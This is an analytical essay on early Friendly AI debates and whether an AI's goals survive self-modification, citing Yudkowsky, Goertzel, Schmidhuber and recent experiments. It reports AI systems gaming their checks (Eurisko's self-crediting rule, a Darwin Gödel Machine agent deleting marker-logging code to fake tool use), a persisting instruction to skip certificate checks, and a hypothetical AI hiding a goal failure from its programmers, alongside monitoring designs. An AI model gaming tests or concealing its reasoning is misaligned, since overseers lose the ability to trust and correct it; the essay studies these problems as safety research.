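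An anchor marks a conclusion whose causes the AI doesn't fully know, as when a programmer says that something seems like a bad idea but isn't sure why. The AI then looks for the missing reasons by questioning the programmer or using what it knows about humans. If the programmer offers an argument that turns out to be wrong, the AI doesn't immediately discard the warning, because there may be a good reason that nobody has put into words.

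Shapers also offer a possible answer to the complexity puzzle, because they put a large body of principles and reasons at the top of the goal system instead of a bare label. CFAI also has the AI keep helping the people around it while it improves itself, so that it keeps gaining experience of what Friendliness involves. But philosophy is hard, and Yudkowsky admitted that a young AI might be unable to use shapers reliably. If they were still "basically useless" to it when a hard takeoff first became possible, as he thought they might be, the top of the goal system could be most brittle at the most critical time.

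### Causal validity semantics

An AI with good shapers could still have a fault in its basic design. Causal validity semantics are meant to let it discount any part of itself, including a goal, that exists because of an error.

Yudkowsky explained causal validity semantics with a typing mistake. An AI sets out to type "friendly", but a stray "q" appears after "fr". It checks whether "frqendly" could be better, finds no reason to think so, and deletes the "q". He wanted the AI to look at its own creation in the same way. Its programmers' purpose led to a design, then to code, and then to the AI's behavior. A bug, a burst of radiation or a badly conceived goal system can interfere anywhere along this chain. The AI should work out what its programmers would have produced without the interference and rewrite itself to match. If they came to regret giving it causal validity semantics at all, it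 should ideally be able to agree and remove them.

This rests on the principle that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." A goal that came from a typo has no more authority than the typo. But Yudkowsky recognized that the principle has no stopping point. The programmers' values came from human evolution, which has no purposes, so at some stage an invalid cause must have had a valid effect. He replied that anyone who uses the principle to eliminate every value also eliminates the reason for using it, though he admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

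Yudkowsky's fallback was to let the full set of shapers, the principles that shape an AI's goals, judge each individual shaper. This can remove a stray rule that conflicts with everything else, but it gives less protection against bad principles that support one another. He thought some correct content was needed at the start, including a preference for altruism and a distrust of rationalization.

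### One mistaken instruction

CFAI traces one instruction through four versions of an AI. A programmer tells the AI, "Love thy mommy and daddy," and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of him.

An AI with fixed supergoals ignores the programmer's protests, because changing its goals would result in fewer copies. Another AI, which has a higher goal of satisfying the programmer, stops making copies at once but proposes to rewire his brain so that everything satisfies him. Fabulich's goal of doing what people ask has the same weakness, since an AI could change people so that they make easier requests. An AI with causal validity semantics understands that the programmer's words matter because they usually show what a sane person in his position would want, and that his correction is better evidence of this than his first attempt. It agrees to change, but it has already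 converted the Midwest. Only the last AI, which has stronger external reference semantics and has practiced on similar mistakes, asks him first.

In the complete design, the instruction would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Evidence.** The AI notes that the programmer typed the sentence and doesn't yet treat it as a goal.
2. **Interpretation.** It considers that Friendliness might involve making copies of him, and keeps other readings open.
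3. **Causes.** It asks what would lead a person to say this. A wish for kindness explains the sentence better than a wish for copies.
4. **Costs.** It compares acting now with asking. Suppose that it is 99% sure of the copies, that making them is worth 100 if it is right and costs 100,000 if it is wrong, and that asking costs 1. Acting has an expected value of −901, and asking has one of 98.
5. **Correction.** The programmer is horrified. The AI treats its reading as an error, drops everything that followed from it and becomes more likely to ask next time.

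The numbers in the fourth step are invented, but the step depends on them. The AI asks only because it already thinks a mistake could be terrible, and that belief has to come from some part of its description that is already right. Structure therefore reduces how much content the programmers have to get right, but they still have to get some of it right. The third step requires the AI to understand people well while it is still young enough for its programmers to correct.

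### Goertzel's upside-down hierarchy

In his May 2002 essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel accepted that Yudkowsky did not mean to program in fixed rules, but objected to what Yudkowsky had put at the top. Goertzel believed that minds organize themselves as a "dual network", a hierarchy combined with a web of cross-links. Concepts become more abstract towards the top of the hierarchy, and the parts of the mind that handle abstract concepts control those that handle concrete ones. He thought complex systems in general tend towards this form.

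Friendliness, which he glossed as being good to humans, seemed to him a concrete value placed above more general ones. He expected a self-modifying AI to eventually correct this inverted order by putting the general values above Friendliness. He also thought it unnatural for a radically nonhuman mind to care most about being good to humans. He estimated the chance of such an upheaval as extremely high, and said that Yudkowsky apparently thought it fairly low.

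Goertzel wanted an AI's top values to be ones it could measure mathematically, such as creating new patterns, maintaining diversity and preserving patterns that had proved useful. Respect for life and happiness, which humans would have to teach, would rank below them. Kindness to humans in particular would follow from the more general values. He stressed that the dual network was only a hypothesis, but thought his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments.

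Yudkowsky replied on 6 May in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that Goertzel had confused two kinds of structure. One arranges categories from concrete to abstract, and the other arranges events by which leads to which. For example, when a person saves money to buy a house, the money is more abstract than the house, but the house is the goal and the money is the means.

Yudkowsky added that people's goals tend to cluster around what psychologists call basic-level categories, which are neither very abstract nor very concrete. These are the most general categories that a person can still picture and handle in a standard way. Most people can picture a chair, for example, and know how to sit on one, but they can't picture furniture in general. He thought that much of Friendliness was already at this level for humans, and that an AI could develop a mind for which it was too. He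 argued that even a highly abstract goal could be stable if known links tied it to concrete cases and the AI kept getting feedback on it, perhaps from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

The distinction refutes Goertzel's argument as he stated it, because the way concepts are ordered doesn't determine how values are ordered. But it doesn't show that Friendliness would last. Goertzel also had an intuition that general values survive rewriting better than specific ones, and neither man had a system to test this on.

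Goertzel's alternative has a drawback that Yudkowsky's brief reply didn't mention. If an AI is good to humans only because this serves more general values, it has no reason to continue when something else serves those values better. An AI that valued new patterns above all might find richer sources of them than people. Goertzel claimed only that the values of life and happiness would have "at least a prayer of survival", so his hierarchy could be more stable but protect humans less.

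### The words left undefined

Goertzel's gloss was narrower than the definition CFAI eventually gives. Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers: the mental equipment that nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and the individual's own beliefs and memories. He thought a Friendly AI should base its morality on the first two layers, not on its programmers' personal views. He imagined superimposing the moral tendencies of all humans. Selfish desires would largely cancel out, because each favors a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other.

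Desires for personal advantage might well cancel out in this way, but a failing that most people share, such as indifference to farm animals, would be reinforced. Yudkowsky expected the AI to correct some shared failings by working out which tendencies people would endorse on reflection, so his definition needed an account of what counts as good reflection.

In 2003, Hibbard criticized both CFAI and the Institute's Guidelines on Friendly AI, a shorter set of recommendations based on CFAI, for this gap. He complained that neither set a rigorous standard for "valid", "good", "mistaken" or "programmers' intentions", so the programmers or the AI would have to decide what the words meant. A rich company could then define them to suit itself and claim to have followed the recommendations. He added that only a superintelligence could separate the layers of everyone's mind, which left open what should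 guide the AI until it became one.

Yudkowsky had deliberately avoided fixing the definitions of words like "good", "valid" and "mistaken" in advance, since a fixed definition might be wrong and the AI was supposed to improve on it. This is a fair reason to leave "good" open, but a weaker one for "valid" and "mistaken", because the AI uses those ideas to decide which corrections to accept. An AI with a faulty idea of a mistake could reject the correction that would have repaired it. But rigorous definitions would not have stopped Hibbard's rich company, which could ignore the Guidelines.

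### Coherent extrapolated volition

In his 2004 revision, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky tried to say what a Friendly AI should aim at without asking its programmers to define the good. He began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was, and Yudkowsky called that hypothetical choice Fred's volition.

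The proposal applies this to everyone. The AI works out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people we wish we were, and had matured together. It acts where those extrapolated wishes agree. In a later example, Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. Without the hatred, Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder isn't part of his volition. The example uses the same tracing of shapers but describes the reflection in slightly more detail.

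Yudkowsky named three things that could go wrong with an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He proposed that the AI should need much more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Within two days he had decided that the rules about agreement were suggestions for a pleasant future society and didn't necessarily belong in the AI's starting instructions. He left them in but added a note explaining this.

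The essay also contains his fullest argument against giving an AI a set of commandments. If human motivation had 245 components and programmers managed to copy ten of them, the AI would disregard the other 235 and might, for instance, keep people safe by taking away their freedom. He thought even this was optimistic, because most such proposals copied moral slogans rather than the emotions that make sense of them. He meant the extrapolation only as a starting procedure. If people's extrapolated wishes favored another arrangement, the AI should replace the procedure or shut down.

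Yudkowsky later said that in his earlier work he shied away from the question of what an AI's goals should be and "took refuge in Friendly AI structure". He thought this had worked, because it gave him a language for describing solutions. Keeping a well-specified goal fixed while an AI rewrote itself now seemed to him relatively straightforward in theory. He considered choosing the goal harder, and finding a framework for specifying goals that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity the hardest problem of the three.

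In 2005 Hibbard granted that Yudkowsky's new theory no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". This was generous, because Yudkowsky had written that the AI would take what it knew about Fred, do "something complicated" and produce Fred's volition. The theory was much clearer about whose wishes should count, but most of the vagueness had moved into the procedure for extrapolating them.

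Hibbard doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would agree on anything, given how many futures are possible. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by requiring that any failure be visible and safe. Hibbard pointed out that a safe failure at the Institute would not stop others from building a superintelligence another way.

He also asked again what would guide the AI before it could extrapolate anyone's wishes. In Yudkowsky's essay, when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI leaves a question open and calls a programmer, or shuts down. This procedure doesn't specify what the AI should want while it is learning.

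## Whether a designed goal survives self-modification and copying

A seed AI rewrites the program that contains its goal, perhaps thousands of times, and may also copy itself. A good goal in the first version doesn't help people if later versions lose it. Yudkowsky argued that the AI itself would prevent that loss, but Goertzel and Leitl each gave reasons to doubt him.

### The pill that Gandhi refuses

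People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful enough AI could edit its own source code and remove any constraint. He replied in 2006 that being able to change one's motives doesn't supply a motive for doing so. He said he would not take a pill that he knew would make him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people stay alive. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar example, in which Gandhi refuses such a pill because he doesn't want to kill anyone.

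An AI would reason in the same way. Suppose it wants to help people and is considering becoming a faster version of itself that no longer cares about them. It predicts that its present self would do 100 units of good over the next year and that the faster version would do 5, by accident. The faster version might be very pleased with its other achievements, but the AI gives that no weight when deciding, so it keeps its present goal. In CFAI, Yudkowsky thought it was trivial to explain why a self-modifying AI wouldn't corrupt its own goals: a Friendly AI wouldn't want to. He added that nobody could force the AI to stay Friendly from outside: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

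By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky concluded that a feature lasts only if the AI would eventually have invented it for itself. If someone replaces a seed AI's sorting routine with a slower one and deletes every record of the original, the AI will eventually notice that sorting is slow and write a fast routine again, because it wants to work efficiently. If someone forces it to believe that the sky is green, a mature AI will eventually spot the anomaly and correct it. Yudkowsky therefore warned programmers against adding rules that the AI had no reason of its own to keep. Safeguards could last, because a young Friendly AI would want them on any other new and untested AI and should reach the same conclusion about itself.

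The argument holds only if the AI correctly predicts what its changes will do, a condition Yudkowsky and colleagues state openly. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows its effect, but he might take it if it were labeled as a vitamin. An AI could make an equivalent mistake by installing a better memory system that unexpectedly alters how it recognizes distress. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that an AI might have to make a million sequential changes to its code without a catastrophic error. For a 99% chance of success, each change could carry a risk of no more than about one in 100 million. They hoped for strong guarantees because a computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic.

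Everitt, Filan and colleagues later put the argument into mathematical form in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and judges the future by its current utility function, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. An agent that judged each future by the goal it would have by then could switch to a goal that was easy to satisfy.

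In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) predicted that, by default, researchers with shallow insights would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly and let its values drift. Once the AI was clever enough to guarantee its own improvements, its values would "freeze (forever)". An AI's desire to keep its goal therefore helps people only if the goal is still right when the AI becomes able to protect it.

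### Eurisko's self-crediting rule

In CFAI, Yudkowsky quotes a 1983 report by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat on Eurisko, a program that invented heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave each a "Worth" of up to 999. One of the first rules it created, h59, soon had nearly the highest possible Worth, and Lenat's team could not at first see why. They then found that h59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture. Another rule was that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be eliminated. That rule was itself machine-made, and it happened to be one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

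Lenat found h59's trick hard to prevent because the rules could access all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually protected a small part of the code so the rest of the system could not modify it.

Yudkowsky thought sealing off the goal system would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but not in the long term. He wanted the AI to treat any change that explicitly referred to its goal system as possibly dangerous, and to make no such change while it was too simple to predict the effects. It would follow this ban because its programmers had told it that such changes would probably do harm. It could make exceptions as its predictions improved, and he thought exceptions would become necessary at that same stage.

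He also explained why a more mature AI would not do what h59 did. Suppose an AI estimates that a subgoal has a 90% chance of serving the goal above it. Changing the stored figure to 100% would make the AI spend more time and resources on the subgoal, which looks like a gain for the subgoal. But the AI judges every action, including edits to itself, by its supergoal. Once it looks far enough ahead to see that the edit would take resources from its other goals, it rejects the edit.

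This is a good answer to h59, because nothing in Eurisko compared a rule's rating with the purpose of the ratings. The ban is a weaker answer because it works only if the AI can tell which changes affect its goals, and a change to another part of the mind might alter a goal without explicitly referring to it. In a footnote about habits, Yudkowsky admitted that an error in the decisions that modify the goal system could cause a catastrophic failure. He wanted the AI to make all such decisions consciously and consider their very long-term consequences.

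### Goertzel's drift objection

Goertzel thought the danger came from changes throughout the mind. In *Novamente goal system*, sent to SL4 on 8 March 2002, Goertzel (2002) shared a draft section on Friendly AI for his book about Novamente. In that design, goals are nodes in a large network. He could approximate Yudkowsky's hierarchy by constantly feeding activation to a node named MaximizeFriendliness and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as special cases of that goal, but he doubted this arrangement would last.

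He gave two versions of the objection. In the first, the AI tries to stay Friendly as it rewrites itself but makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. He thought such an error was almost inevitable at some point. The AI then uses its weakened judgment to evaluate the next rewrite, which makes another mistake more likely.

The second version doesn't require an error. A concept's meaning consists of its relations to other concepts, and a major rewrite changes many of them at once, so the Friendliness node could look the same while its meaning changed. Suppose that an AI's idea of Friendliness refers to "consent", and that a rewrite improves its understanding of persuasion. It might begin to treat agreement it obtained through skilful persuasion as consent, even though nobody had edited the goal and every step may have looked like an improvement.

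Goertzel considered giving the AI a further goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change substantially. He thought this would be very hard to ensure, and that even a superhuman Novamente probably could not keep the concept's full meaning constant. A future AI might discover how to do so, but perhaps only after its concept of Friendliness had already drifted.

Goertzel's remedy was for the AI to go on living among friendly humans. Human minds tend to keep the same definitions as the minds they deal with often, so this would make the AI more likely to keep a human idea of Friendliness. Goertzel thought it quite possible that nothing else would work, but he described even this as "not a demonstrable panacea". The AI would presumably influence the humans too, and a superhuman AI might change their definitions more than they changed its own.

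### A weather system or a mind

The dispute resumed on SL4 in May 2002, when Goertzel argued that anyone who had worked with "complex nonlinear dynamical systems" knew how hard it was to predict their stability from first principles. In such systems, small differences can grow into large ones. He cited heuristic arguments about the stability of weather systems, which were popular until the 1970s, when Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He suspected that people could not study the stability of goal systems properly until they had AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees to experiment with.

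Yudkowsky rejected the description, replying on 3 May that a Friendly AI is an intelligent being that makes choices. He wrote that its builders would have "screwed up the job completely" if someone looking at the finished system saw only a self-modifying goal system following a complex dynamic, instead of a mind that understood philosophy and was trying to improve itself. He added that people who pictured the AI's self-improvement as random drift would fail to look for "the forces that make it more than random drift".

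Both descriptions can be true of the same machine. An aircraft on autopilot is a dynamical system, and it also has a controller that detects when it leaves its course and steers it back. Engineers can often show that such a system is stable without being able to predict its exact path. Yudkowsky was therefore right that calling the AI a dynamical system didn't show that its goals would drift. But his description of the mind he hoped to build was no evidence that anyone could build it. Goertzel's proposal to experiment first was sensible if progress was slow, but dangerous if a chimpanzee-level AI could soon improve itself far beyond that level.

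This table uses simple arithmetic to show what they disagreed about. In the first row, each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of destroying the goal, and nothing repairs it. In the other rows, each rewrite moves the goal a random distance, typically one unit, in either direction.

| Assumption | After 100 rewrites | After 1,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk of losing the goal each time, no repair | 37% chance that it is intact | 0.004% chance |
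| Random deviations, no correction | Typical deviation of 10 | 32 |
| The AI corrects a hundredth of the deviation each time | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| The AI corrects a tenth of the deviation each time | 2.3 | 2.3 |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for this kind of AI. They show that even modest correction can stop deviations from growing without limit. Yudkowsky expected the AI to correct itself through its own understanding of what Friendliness was for, whereas Goertzel expected humans to do most of the correcting. Goertzel's first scenario is worse than any of the cases in the last three rows, because the error also weakens the AI's ability to correct it. An AI that begins by removing a tenth of its deviation may later remove only a hundredth, and later still may regard the deviation as correct.

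The third and fourth rows also depend on the assumption that a small deviation does little harm. If a small error can make Friendliness fail entirely, as one wrong digit in a telephone number reaches a stranger, then a deviation that stays at 2.3 gives no assurance of safety. Yudkowsky moved towards that view after 2002, when he began to insist that each rewrite preserve the goal exactly.

### Copies and basins of attraction

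Goertzel had raised a related worry about copies a year earlier, in an exchange with Yudkowsky that he published in his online diary on 28 January 2001 (Goertzel, 2001). He accepted that AIs would probably be mentally healthier than humans, but he expected them to become indifferent to people rather than hostile. He thought most AIs would find other AIs more interesting, and that friendliness to humans might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list".

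His evidence came from genetic algorithms, where he had found that the starting point made little difference. An evolving population tends to end up in a large "basin of attraction", a set of starting points that all lead to the same result. If indifference had a larger basin than friendliness, random changes would eventually make most AIs indifferent.

Suppose that in each generation 1% of the copies of Friendly AIs become indifferent and 0.1% of the copies of indifferent AIs become Friendly. In the long run about 9% of the population is Friendly, whatever the starting share. If the AIs detect and discard 99% of the copies that turn indifferent, the long-run share is about 91%. Goertzel's conclusion therefore depends on nobody examining the copies.

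In his exchange with Goertzel, Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution needs replication, and that the replication must be imperfect. He didn't see how copying itself would help a Friendly AI be Friendly, or why it would let any copies have a different goal system. Goertzel answered with an imaginary AI #74, which thinks of a change that might make it smarter but can't predict the results in detail, so it tries the change on a clone rather than risk it on itself. In that case, Goertzel argued, imperfect copying is a good way to learn. He added that AIs with the same goal might still compete for computers because they disagreed about how to achieve it. He strongly suspected that the first AIs able to copy themselves unaided would want to keep their offspring Friendly, but he doubted that this would still be true "of the 99'th generation after that".

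Leitl expected something similar from a single AI that got far ahead of its rivals. As he understood Yudkowsky's plan in September 2000, such an AI would hold its position by being first and keeping everyone else from catching up, until some force inside or outside dislodged it. He warned that Darwin would come in by the back door as this AI kept rewriting itself. He also thought the winner would later "radiate", or split into many diverging kinds. On 27 September, Yudkowsky asked what supergoal could make that a good subgoal, and said he could see it happening only if the AI had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at the expense of its own welfare.

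Selection can happen without anyone choosing it, so the question is fair only if radiation has to be the AI's own decision. If a copying error gives one AI in a million a preference for making more copies, that AI's descendants will become more common unless something stops them. AI #74 has a good reason to make the copies in which such an error might occur.

In CFAI, Yudkowsky asked whether a community of AIs could police itself, and he thought it could. He expected most mutations that damaged Friendliness to be blatant, and subtler ones to be progressively rarer. The AIs would screen each design twice, first with a tenth of their available capacity, which should be enough to catch every fault, and then with all of it. If the second screen ever caught a fault that the first had missed, the AIs should treat this as a mock catastrophe and abandon the whole arrangement. He expected about a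 thousand such warnings before a fault got past both screens.

To do lasting harm, a fault would have to pass the screening, go unnoticed by the AI carrying it and by that AI's neighbors, and help that AI reproduce. The community could also keep versions of the original AI, with the original goal system, to detect slow changes. Humans had none of these protections, yet the species "still spits out a genuine altruist every now and then". Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AIs should have enough self-awareness "to smash evolution flat".

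This is a serious answer to Goertzel's point about basins, which was based on programs that cannot inspect their offspring. Its weak point is the estimate of a thousand warnings, which assumes that the two screens rarely miss the same fault. Both would rely on the same AI's idea of Friendliness, so an error in that idea could lead both to approve the same bad design. The archived originals are the best part of the plan, because they don't drift. But an original may be too simple to understand a descendant thousands of versions later, and if the descendant explains itself, the original has to decide whether to believe it. The plan also covers only AIs that begin as Friendly members of the community, not AIs built by someone else.

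### Changing only what the machine can prove

If an AI had proof of what each change would do, it would not have to rely on fallible prediction. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program of this kind, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works as follows:

1. **Starting point.** The machine begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its utility function and what its designers know about the environment.
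2. **Search.** The proof searcher looks for possible rewrites together with proofs about them.
3. **Test.** It needs a proof that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
4. **Rewrite.** When it finds one, it makes the change, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it can prove that the switch scores higher under the old one, which makes Gandhi's reasoning a formal rule. The proof must also take the future into account by showing that switching now is better than continuing to search, since further search might find a better rewrite.

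Because it requires proof, Schmidhuber's machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, however useful, and he notes that in some environments it could never prove any. The proofs are also only as good as the axioms. In his main example, utility is the total reward that the machine expects to receive for the rest of its life, and in "certain uninteresting environments" it gets the most reward by becoming dumb. If the best strategy is to trigger its own pleasure center as quickly as possible forever, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would still meet the proof requirement, which ensures only that changes serve the machine's utility formula.

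### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky later found a difficulty in the proof-based approach. In 2013, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced a draft paper on research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. They used the word "tiling" for agents that approve building very similar agents, with similar goals, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. As LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains, an agent in a purely logical system can trust its successors if it can prove that whatever they conclude will be true. The obvious way to do this fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

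Suppose a parent AI reasons with a set of axioms, T, and wants to build a more intelligent successor. It will do so only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe.

1. The parent can't check the actions one by one. If it could foresee them all, it wouldn't need a more intelligent successor.
2. It can instead design the successor to act only after proving from T that the action is safe.
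3. It then knows that, for anything the successor does, there is a proof from T that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs the principle that whatever T proves about safety is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that T can already prove directly. The parent therefore can't establish the principle for actions it hasn't examined.

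The parent cannot prove that the successor is safe, even if it is, and even though both follow exactly the same standard. The parent could avoid this problem by giving the successor weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor would then have to give its own successor still weaker axioms. A series of AIs that began with 100 levels of strength would run out of levels after about 100 generations, so this approach would not work for an AI that needs a million rewrites.

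The obstacle applies to an AI that demands complete logical proof, and a less demanding one may avoid it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome. An agent that accepts strong evidence in place of proof can approve its successor, but it then has to consider how small doubts add up over many generations.

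### Agents that make small mistakes

Goertzel (2008) returned to the problem that August in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. He treated self-modification as a mathematical function that an AI applies repeatedly to its goals, and asked whether the goals stabilize or drift. He represented goals that refer to themselves, such as a goal that includes its own preservation, with hypersets, which are sets that can contain themselves. He thought the analysis suggested that important human goals might plausibly survive, a more hopeful view than he had taken in 2002. But he warned readers that he had not proved anything, and he did not resolve how severe drift would be in practice.

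Nick Tarleton, commenting on the post, objected to giving an AI an extra top-level goal of preserving its objectives. He argued that if the designers could foresee situations in which abandoning the main goal would look deceptively attractive, a capable AI could foresee them too and be careful. The extra goal would only divert resources from helping people to defending the AI's goal system. Tarleton allowed an exception for an AI that was badly biased or less intelligent than a human. Goertzel's worry in 2002 was broader, since he doubted that even a superhuman Novamente could keep the full meaning of Friendliness constant.

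Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak tested the dispute most directly in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). They added small imperfections to the mathematical model that Everitt and colleagues had used, and found that only some of these imperfections can compound through self-modification.

Suppose an agent can earn at most one unit of value per step and values each step 1% less than the one before, so its whole future is worth at most 100 units. It may also pick an option up to 0.1 units worse than the best. A loss of 15 units that begins 500 steps from now counts as only about 0.1 units today, so the agent may accept a change to itself that causes such a loss. After roughly 690 steps, the agent could lose everything it could have achieved. By contrast, an agent that always picks the best option according to its own utility function, but whose function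 is wrong by up to 0.001 per step, keeps that function and never loses more than 0.2 units.

These numbers are examples, but the formulas come from Tětek and colleagues. They studied the worst case and emphasize that not every imperfect agent would do so badly. They also assumed that the agent could modify itself without limit and that no human could correct it. Under these assumptions, Goertzel was right that a small flaw can grow until the goal is lost. But Yudkowsky could point out that a small error in describing the goal need not grow if the agent chooses well.

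### What self-modifying agents have done

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a working variant of Schmidhuber's machine. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial, so they tested each change instead. Their system starts with one coding agent built on a language model. The agent studies logs of its attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive if it can still edit code. Later rounds can start from any version in the archive.

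After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on a software-repair benchmark, up from 20%. Its gains carried over to a second benchmark that was not used in its development. The language model stayed the same throughout, and the agents could not alter the procedure that selected them, much as Eurisko's rules could not alter Lenat's protected code.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the language model from faking tool use, which it sometimes did by writing out both a command and an invented result. To detect this, the system put special markers in the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's own text meant that the tool use was faked. Agent 114 got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to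 change them. Agent 96 scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the functions were visible.

Version 114 repeated h59's trick more than forty years later, in a far more capable program. The experiment doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive anyone. According to a comment in its new code, the purpose of the change was to use "structured format instead of text markers", which is the sort of tidying a programmer might do in good faith. The scoring would have rewarded the change whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The instruction to leave the markers alone, which failed here, resembles the ban that Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to follow because its programmers had told it to. He would have answered that this agent had no supergoal that gave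 it a reason to care about real tool use. That is true, but nobody has yet built a self-modifying agent with such a supergoal.

A fault can also persist after the tests that produced it are replaced. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of improvement. Roesner and Kohno included tasks whose websites lacked the usual identity certificates. The first agent wrote a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Yudkowsky wanted good goals to persist in this way, but here the system preserved a harmful instruction.

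The experiment also suggests that correction requires checking for the particular fault. Pu and colleagues report that studies of systems that rewrite their own improvement methods have mostly measured gains in ability. Few have examined whether safety rules survive the rewriting and whether people can still step in.

*SAHOO* (2026) tries to supply such correction from outside. It combines several signals into a Goal Drift Index, learns from calibration data how much drift to tolerate, and adds a penalty that discourages the system from breaking its safety constraints as it improves. The paper tests this method on three kinds of benchmark task. The method is closer to Goertzel's remedy than to Yudkowsky's because it doesn't rely on the AI to want its goal preserved. The index can detect only changes that affect its signals, so it might miss the kind of change Goertzel worried about in 2002,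 in which a goal looks the same while its meaning changes.

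## What it meant for goals to be inspectable and verifiable

Goertzel feared that a goal could drift, keeping its name while its meaning changed. Checking for this would require looking inside the AI's mind, which the case for designed goals assumes people can do. Calling such goals "verifiable" conflated three demands: that people can read what the AI wants now, reconstruct how it came to want it, and prove that it will keep wanting it after it rewrites itself.

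A builder can meet one of these demands and fail the others. Suppose a hospital's AI has the goal of keeping patients healthy. An engineer who can read the goal knows what it is today, and with a complete log she may be able to trace it to the doctors rather than to a corrupted file. She still doesn't know whether next month's version will have the same goal. A proof that the goal will never change would settle that, but if the goal were wrong, the proof would mean the error was permanent.

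CFAI (2001) dealt mainly with reading and reconstruction. Proof became prominent between about 2003 and 2006, after Yudkowsky had decided that he had to know it was safe to proceed before doing so. Schmidhuber's machine, which changes itself only when it can prove the change is beneficial, also dates from 2003, but it came from academic AI, not the Institute.

### A rule against hiding thoughts

In CFAI, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if an AI that understood people suffered a catastrophic failure of Friendliness. It would probably realize that it and its programmers now wanted different things. Its best plan would be to act Friendly and hide the change until it became superintelligent. Programmers who had been able to read its thoughts before the failure might find nothing wrong afterward.

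His remedy, which took little effort, was to get the AI's help in advance. An AI that is still Friendly can understand that a later version of itself might go wrong. Its programmers can teach it an "ethical injunction" against obscuring its thoughts, a rule it keeps even when it sees no harm in an exception. The AI and the programmers then build a subsystem that automatically summarizes the AI's thoughts in readable language and writes the summaries to a record that nobody can alter. If the AI decides to hide something, the subsystem records that decision before the hiding starts.

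Yudkowsky listed three conditions for this to work. The wish to hide must be visible at the level of thought that the subsystem records, a human using trusted tools must be able to recognize it, and the subsystem must record it before the AI can plan and carry out the concealment. He thought the method was "better than nothing". An AI that has lost its Friendliness may also lose the injunction, so the protection comes mostly from the record. A plan made of many small, innocent-looking thoughts might never produce an alarming entry.

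Modern language models offer a rough comparison, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and picked out cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. The written reasoning often omitted what had changed the answer, which shows that Yudkowsky's condition about visibility can fail even when a model isn't concealing anything on purpose. The experiment doesn't show that these models were.

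### The flight recorder

The less demanding method was a substitute for what Yudkowsky called a flight recorder, which would not depend on the AI's cooperation. The recorder relies on determinism: a fully deterministic computer that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs at the same moments always does the same thing. A project that has recorded every input can therefore replay the AI's history and stop at any instant to examine its mind.

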